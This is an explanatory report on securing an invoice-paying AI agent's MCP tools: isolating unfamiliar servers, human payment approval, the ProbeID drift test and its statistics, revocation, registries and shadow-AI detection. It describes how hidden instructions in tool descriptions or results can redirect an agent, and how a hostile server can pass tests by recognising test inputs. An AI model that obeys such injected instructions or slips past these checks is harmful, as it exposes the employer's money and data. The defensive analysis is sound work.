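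A remote server endangers other tools mainly through the model's prompt. The company can give the unfamiliar checker to a second agent that has no other tools. The main program sends that agent a tax number and accepts only "valid", "invalid" or "unknown". Any instructions hidden in the checker's description or results then reach only an agent that cannot pay anyone. Ye and colleagues mention IsolateGPT, a research system that separates tools for a similar purpose, and note that it cannot prevent harm within the malicious tool itself. Similarly, TaxCheck could still return "valid" for a false number.

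The host can require a person to confirm actions with serious consequences, such as payments to a new account. But most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment missed a clearly dangerous command, and they missed it more often after many earlier prompts. A finance officer who approves three payments a day may do better, but if she also has to approve every ledger lookup, she will probably check the payments less carefully.

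Confirmation should therefore be rare, and each request should contain what the reviewer needs to decide. The program can show the account number on the invoice beside the one it is about to send to the bank. It should take both numbers from the original data rather than from the model's summary, which may be false if the model has followed hostile instructions. If the numbers differ, the program can block the payment without asking anyone. The officer then has to judge only what a program cannot, such as whether the company ordered the goods.

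### Has it changed since?

A server can change after the company has approved it. Chen and colleagues recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, then repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Although they kept every server at a fixed version, the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers should change. Another three were the reinstalled tools with the new error messages. The last recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the originals, and after 55 days they differed as much as the researchers' measure allows. The researchers suspect a change in the service behind the tool but did not find the cause. None of the seven changes is evidence of malice. The researchers had picked servers that were well known, read-only and free to use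 without a login, so the share of seven in 59 may not hold for other tools.

The researchers' system, ProbeID, turns the same idea into a security check. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores the answers. Later, it resends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new answers with the stored ones. Each comparison gives a distance from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), and ProbeID averages the distances. It ignores fields that normally change with every call, such as timestamps. The ignored fields include "date", so ProbeID would not detect a wrong registration date that a tax checker returned in that field.

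ProbeID can also pick out the approved tool from a group of imitations. In a test with saved answers from real tools, each tool had eight imitations with the same description. ProbeID chose the right one in 95.6% of cases, compared with about 11% for the better of two search methods that read only descriptions. In the remaining 4.4%, an imitation gave the same answers as the approved tool to every test input. Checking whether the answers were identical worked as well as using the averaged distance.

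Chen and colleagues calculated how many test inputs are enough for this choice. Let m be the number of inputs and n + k the number of candidates, where n are ordinary tools and k are imitations. γ is the smallest gap between the average distance of a wrong tool and that of the right one, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. A measured average can differ from the true one by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one candidate's average is off by γ/2 or more to 2e^(−mγ²/2). If no average is off by that much, the right tool still has the smallest distance. Adding up this chance for all n + k candidates and keeping the total below δ gives

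m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ).

If there are nine candidates, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, m must exceed (2/0.25) × ln(360), or 47.1, so 48 test inputs are enough. With ninety candidates, m must exceed 8 × ln(3,600), or 65.5, so 66 inputs are enough. Ten times as many candidates need only 18 more inputs, although the total number of calls rises from 432 to 5,940 because every candidate has to answer every input. The size of the gap, γ, affects the number of inputs much more than the number of candidates does. If the closest imitation differs by only 0.1, nine candidates need 1,178 inputs.

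The formula assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that the test inputs are a random, independent sample. Once the company has chosen TaxCheck, there is usually only one server to test, and ProbeID checks whether it still matches its stored answers. ProbeID accepts the server if its average distance exceeds the tool's normal variation by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With 48 inputs and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 0.196. A checker that used to answer consistently could now get nine of the 48 completely wrong and still pass. With a single input, the allowance is 1.36, and since no distance can exceed 1, every answer passes. When the researchers applied a threshold of this kind to the 59 public tools, it detected only three of the seven changes. Three of the four tools it missed had one test input.

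A tax department can be stricter and investigate every changed answer, because a tax number's status should change only for a known reason. If a hostile update altered one answer in twenty at random, a test of 48 inputs would detect at least one change with a probability of 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%. If the update altered the answer for only one fraudulent supplier, the test would almost certainly miss it.

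Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID with a working agent. They gave the agent 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They then replaced the servers with versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. To find the errors, they repeated each call on the original server.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
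|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |

ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were honest. The benchmark's own scoring rated every task as successful, including those with wrong values. A company therefore cannot assume that its tools are sound just because the agent finishes its work.

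All the remaining errors came from two tools, because no test input triggered the changes made to them. One tool calculates with a table of numbers that the user has already stored under a name. The test inputs named tables that nobody had created, so the honest and hostile versions both replied that the table did not exist. The other tool converts several units at once, and the system could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which used an altered conversion. Both tools passed every time and would keep passing however often ProbeID repeated those inputs, so someone who knows each tool has to write better ones.

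The check also needs many calls. ProbeID sent up to 512 inputs each time it tested a tool, for a total of 126,428 calls. A simpler version that sent up to 32 inputs and looked for identical answers needed 8,412 calls and left eight tasks with errors. The researchers chose those settings after seeing earlier results, so the settings may work less well elsewhere. If TaxCheck charges for each lookup, the department might send a few dozen test numbers a week, and more after any announced update.

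Repeated tests have further limits. A dishonest operator who recognises the test inputs can answer them correctly and lie about the rest, so the department should keep the inputs secret and replace them from time to time. Comparing answers also can't expose an email server that secretly copies every invoice to the server's owner, because it gives the same answers as an honest one. Testing also means running the tool, so a payment tool needs a test account that cannot move real money. If a tool remembers earlier calls, each test has to start from a fresh copy. In an experiment with a simple counter, ProbeID could not recognise even the honest tool until the researchers reset the counter before each test.

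When a tool's definition or answers change, the host should block it until someone approves it again. Metere's examples are a read-only tool that begins to alter data and a tool that begins to ask for personal information. The reviewer should see the old and new versions side by side. If the update is legitimate, she also has to replace ProbeID's stored answers, but she should check the new ones against another source first, because a wrong answer could become the standard for every later test. A weather tool would need constant re-approval under this rule, so the company should apply it only to tools whose answers ought to stay the same.

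If the change looks hostile, the company has to withdraw the server's access, and deleting the server from a list is not enough. Hou and colleagues warn that old credentials can keep working after an update. The company should cancel the server's tokens and keys, delete stored copies of its tool definitions, and then confirm that a call to the server fails. It should also check which payments have relied on the server since the server last passed a test.

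Withdrawal is harder when the problem is a stolen signing key. Metere's system lets the operator give each key an expiry date, but it cannot yet announce that a key is no longer safe. The strict version also locks its list of keys after it starts, which prevents an attacker from adding a key but presumably means an operator must restart the host to remove one. Hou and colleagues propose building identity checks, access rules and logs into MCP itself. They support their design with examples and a list of which control addresses which threat.

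### Checks against failures

| Failure | Most useful checks | What can still get through | What the company might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a trusted tool | An address or key that the company got independently | An attacker with a stolen key | An unknown address or key |
| Exaggerated description | A test with known answers, or a description generated from the code | Errors on inputs that nobody tested | Wrong answers to known numbers |
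| Hidden instructions | A separate agent for the unfamiliar tool, and a closed list of tools | False answers from the tool itself | Refused calls or odd arguments in the log |
| Malicious code in a working server | Isolation and narrow permissions | Misuse of data that the tool needs for its job | Blocked network connections |
| Change after approval | Hashes of packages and definitions, and repeated test inputs | Changes that no test input reaches | A hash or an answer that no longer matches |

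## Who decides which tools an agent may use

Tests and signatures give a company evidence about TaxCheck, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Five parties could set that rule:

| Who decides | What they can know | What they gain from the choice | Who bears the loss if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The task and perhaps the supplier, but rarely who runs the tool | A finished job today | Usually her employer, whose money and data the agent handles |
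| The maker of the AI application | The results of its own scans and tests, and usage across all its customers | A product that can do more | Mostly the customer, though a scandal would also hurt the maker |
| The employer | Its own data, contracts and payments, but often not which servers its staff have installed | Fewer incidents, in return for slower work | The employer |
| A registry | Which domain or account published an entry | More entries, and so more visitors | Whoever relies on the entry |
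| A search service that ranks tools | How well a tool's text matches a request, and perhaps how often people use it | More searches, and possibly fees for placement | The searcher, who may never learn of a better tool |

The employer is the only party that bears most of the loss from its own mistakes. Anthropic tells users to connect only to servers from developers and organisations they trust, and points out that it doesn't run third-party servers or control how they handle data. A contract with TaxCheck could shift some of the loss to TaxCheck, but a company whose agent has just found the server has no such contract.

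### Open search and approved lists

The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (ARD) says in its introduction that "a client cannot use a capability it does not know exists", and that a company can't expect every employee to know which internal tools and approved outside services suit each task. This is a good argument for search even in a company that reviews everything.

The ARD working group's *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* is designed for many search services, each "applying its own trust, ranking, and access policies". Microsoft compares this to DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. A company's DNS server can answer for both private and public names, and its ARD service could likewise combine internal tools, paid services and selected public ones.

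Defenders of approved lists argue that someone should examine a tool before it gets a user's authority, because a payment made with that authority may be impossible to reverse. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that installs packages, starts MCP servers and calls outside services "all with the rights of the user who runs it". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells companies a registry based on prior approval, in which an employee's search shows only tools "meeting internally defined criteria".

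The MCP Registry's maintainers check who controls a server's name and leave the screening of servers to others. The best reason to do this is that a bank and a hobbyist need different standards, and both can build on the same open index. But an agent that searches that index directly gets no screening.

A company can use ARD to search a list of approved tools, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about what should happen when a search returns a tool that nobody at the company has reviewed. ARD leaves that decision to whoever designs the system.

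### Two admission rules

Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists MCP servers, which Anthropic calls connectors, for all its Claude products. When a developer submits one, Anthropic scans it automatically for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as "Community". Anthropic may then select connectors that seem highly useful and give them a slower "Verified" review, in which people test each tool.

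Neither label means a connector is safe for payments. Anthropic warns that "Verification isn't a security audit". The review covers quality, compatibility and compliance with the policy at the time. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector she authorizes. Anthropic's directory policy provides for continuing reviews after listing, but a developer can change a connector's tools at any time.

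Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are packages that can combine connectors and skills. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic centraliza la publicación de plugins para Claude en un nuevo portal* (2026), every new version goes through automatic checks and a security scan, and a person reviews each new listing. If an update fails, users keep the last published version. This works for packages because their contents are fixed, but it doesn't work for remote servers.

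An approval can also come to cover more than the reviewer saw. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* announced a public beta in which servers supply skills alongside tools. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports that these skills update with the server, without the user installing anything, and that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how anyone reviews them. A company that approved TaxCheck for its lookup tool could later find that it also gives the model instructions for handling invoices. The approval should specify whether it includes skills.

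The AWS registry lets the employer set the standard for approving tools. An administrator approves each record before employees can find it, and can later withdraw it from search. For development work, the administrator can turn on automatic approval, which makes new records visible at once. The accounts department should check that this setting is off in the registry its payment agent uses. Hiding a record doesn't disconnect the server, so the host also has to refuse servers that are not on the list.

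### Can review keep up?

Microsoft argues that curated directories can't keep up with the number of tools. Anthropic's directory partly supports this. It has more than 10,000 connectors, by the company's unverified count, and Anthropic handles that volume by listing most of them after an automatic scan. If a thorough review took four hours, one full-time reviewer would need more than 20 years to review 10,000 connectors.

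Review fails to keep pace mainly when a list of servers is meant to serve everyone. A single company has far fewer to review. If each review took four hours, 40 servers would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's time, plus further work whenever a server changed. The four hours are an assumption, but even a much longer review would be practical for an accounts department with a dozen servers.

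Approval can also fail because employees don't wait for it. InfoQ (2026) describes companies in which nobody knows which agents exist, who owns them or whether anyone approved them. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Accounts clerks probably install fewer servers than developers do. The vendor also found that some of the developers' servers were missing from the company's central inventory, and it reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use.

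Surveys of general AI use also suggest that employers miss much of it. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Banning employees from bringing their own AI tools may not help much. Another study they cite modelled such bans and found almost as much remaining risk as with only basic measures. The model uses chosen parameters, so the result illustrates how a ban could fail without measuring how often bans do.

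Agents may make the problem grow faster, because they can write scripts and set up servers that nobody approved, and some of these can create more. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show that the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if they produce new ones faster than the company retires them. If a company has 100 unapproved tools that lead to ten new ones each month, and IT removes five, the total grows by 5% a month. If both rates stay the same, it doubles in a little over 14 months. These numbers are only an illustration, and the researchers stress that their model is not a measurement.

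Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find such agents. Every hour, it scans a Windows computer for programs that contact a language model service, checks whether they also run commands, and reads configuration files that list MCP servers. If it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI programs and 9 ordinary workloads, repeating the test five times. They also included "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but contact a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler detection rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most runs.

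The scanner found an agent that ran only intermittently in about one scan in three. If scans were independent, all eight scans in a working day would miss such an agent about 4% of the time ((2/3)^8). An agent that runs once for a few minutes could easily go undetected. The tested version also missed MCP servers configured in a project's own folder. According to AWS (2026), the AWS registry can automatically detect agents across an organisation on AWS's own runtime and gateways, but that would not include a server on a clerk's laptop.

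Since the company can't count on seeing every agent, it should also enforce the list at the ledger and the bank. The ledger's authorization server can refuse tokens to AI applications the company hasn't approved. An unapproved agent on a clerk's laptop then can't get its own token, although it might still use a browser where the clerk is logged in. The company also needs to answer requests for new tools quickly, perhaps within two working days, because a clerk who waits a month has more reason to use a tool without approval.

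### Can ranking resist manipulation?

A search service has to rank one tax checker above the others, and publishers know this. ARD registries match requests against sample queries that publishers write themselves. Honest publishers may put little effort into these. Of the nine publishers that API Evangelist found, four had no sample queries and two had no descriptions. A publisher who cares only about placement will fill in everything, and could get its tool ranked above a better one without making any false claims.

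Ranking tools by use depends less on how publishers describe them. Anthropic ranks its directory this way, and the *ARD Specification* allows for it. But popular tools stay popular because people see them first, and a good new checker for a small country would start near the bottom. A publisher might also generate false use with its own accounts. High use is also weak evidence that a checker's answers are correct, since most users never find out whether they are.

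Anthropic rules out paid placement in its connector directory, which it describes as "not pay-to-play", and says it doesn't recommend one connector over another. Claude also suggests connectors during a conversation when they seem relevant, and every listed connector is eligible. If Claude suggests one of four tax checkers, that checker gains an advantage even though nobody paid for it. ARD lets each service set its own ranking policy, so a company should ask the operator whether publishers can pay for a higher ranking.

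None of these rankings is strong enough to decide which tool may release a payment. ARD's own rules also forbid treating a relevance score as a measure of trust, but an agent that always connects to the first result does this in practice. A company can avoid this by using the ranking only to choose which tools to review first.

### Does one approver gain too much power?

Microsoft writes, "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." It gives this as a reason for companies to run their own discovery services, but the point applies equally to the maker of a popular AI application. TaxCheck loses one customer if an employer rejects it, but could lose most of its market if a major application drops it from the only directory most users see. The application's maker may also sell a competing service.

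Users can connect a server that isn't in Anthropic's directory by adding it as a custom connector, but most will probably choose from what the directory shows them. Competition between search services could limit a directory's influence over that choice, but only if an agent's owner can easily switch between services. API Evangelist found that, as of July 2026, no AI application queried an ARD registry unless a developer had set up the connection by hand.

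The companies behind ARD have their own interest in who controls access. Digital Today cites a report by The Information that ARD could let established business software companies build up AI products without losing their customers to Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and others hope their own apps will become where users start requests. In one announcement, Google argues for a "decentralized and open" system and promotes its own registry, which lets companies fix tool versions and restrict which outside services agents may contact.

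Anthropic and OpenAI were not among ARD's launch partners, although Forkast notes that both are Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation. They were still absent in August 2026, when the project's GitHub profile, ards-project's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) Specification*, listed the same eleven companies as in June.

Agent Finder's older *Contributors* list has Anthropic as "pending confirmation" and Amazon in the core team. Neither company is among the eleven, and neither list includes an explanation. Amazon seems to favour the idea, since an AWS post describes how its registry and ARD can work together. The connectors that add ARD's search to Claude and ChatGPT come from the ARD project, so they are not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI supports it.

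### A rule for the invoice agent

The employer should set the rule for the accounts agent, since it knows what each payment is for and loses the money if a check fails. It can use the other parties' scans, labels and rankings as evidence. The rule should be stricter for riskier calls, because a tool safe enough to look up a public fact may not be safe enough to release a payment.

| Call | Who or what may handle it | Conditions |
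|---|---|---|
| Look up a public fact, such as the format of a Swiss tax number | A newly found tool | A separate agent makes the call, with no login and no company data |
| Make a trial check of a supplier's tax number | A newly found tool | It receives only the number, and its answer may stop a payment but never release one |
| Make the tax check that releases a payment | An approved tool | The host blocks the tool if its definition or test answers change |
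| Match an invoice to an order in the ledger | An approved tool | It has permission to read but not to write |
| Pay a known supplier up to 10,000 euros | An approved tool | A program compares the account number and amount with the original records |
| Pay a new supplier, a changed account or more than 10,000 euros | An approved tool, after a person agrees | She sees the original invoice beside the payment details |
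| Approve a tool or widen its permissions | A person | She is not the clerk who asked for it |

For the Swiss invoice, the agent could try TaxCheck immediately. If TaxCheck returns "invalid", the agent holds the payment and tells a clerk. If it returns "valid", the agent still waits for the clerk to check the number with the Swiss authorities and then for the finance officer to approve the new payee. The trial saves little time on this invoice, but if the department records TaxCheck's answers alongside the authorities' for a few months, it will have better evidence for deciding whether to approve the tool.

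Whether a tool is worth reviewing depends on how often the department needs it. Suppose a review costs 200 euros in staff time, a false "valid" would lose a payment of 8,000 euros, and the review would remove that risk completely. For a single payment, the review is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 200/8,000, or 2.5%. Spread over 50 payments, the review costs 4 euros per payment, and the threshold falls to 0.05%. A real review won't catch everything, so the thresholds would be somewhat higher. For a country that comes up twice a year, a clerk can look up the number herself.

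A marketplace that pays thousands of sellers may not be able to wait for a clerk each time. It could let a newly found checker release small payments, for example up to 50 euros per seller, and accept the occasional loss. It would also need to cap the total for each new tool, for example at 1,000 euros a day, because an attacker who succeeds once with 50 euros can repeat the attack through many seller accounts.

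The host has to enforce these rules itself. Anthropic suggests that servers ask the user to confirm before spending money or deleting data, but a hostile server can skip that step. The host should therefore hold any payment that needs a person's approval until it has recorded that approval.

Each approval should also have an owner and an end date. If the clerk who looked after TaxCheck changes jobs, or a year passes without a new review, the host should treat TaxCheck as a newly found tool.
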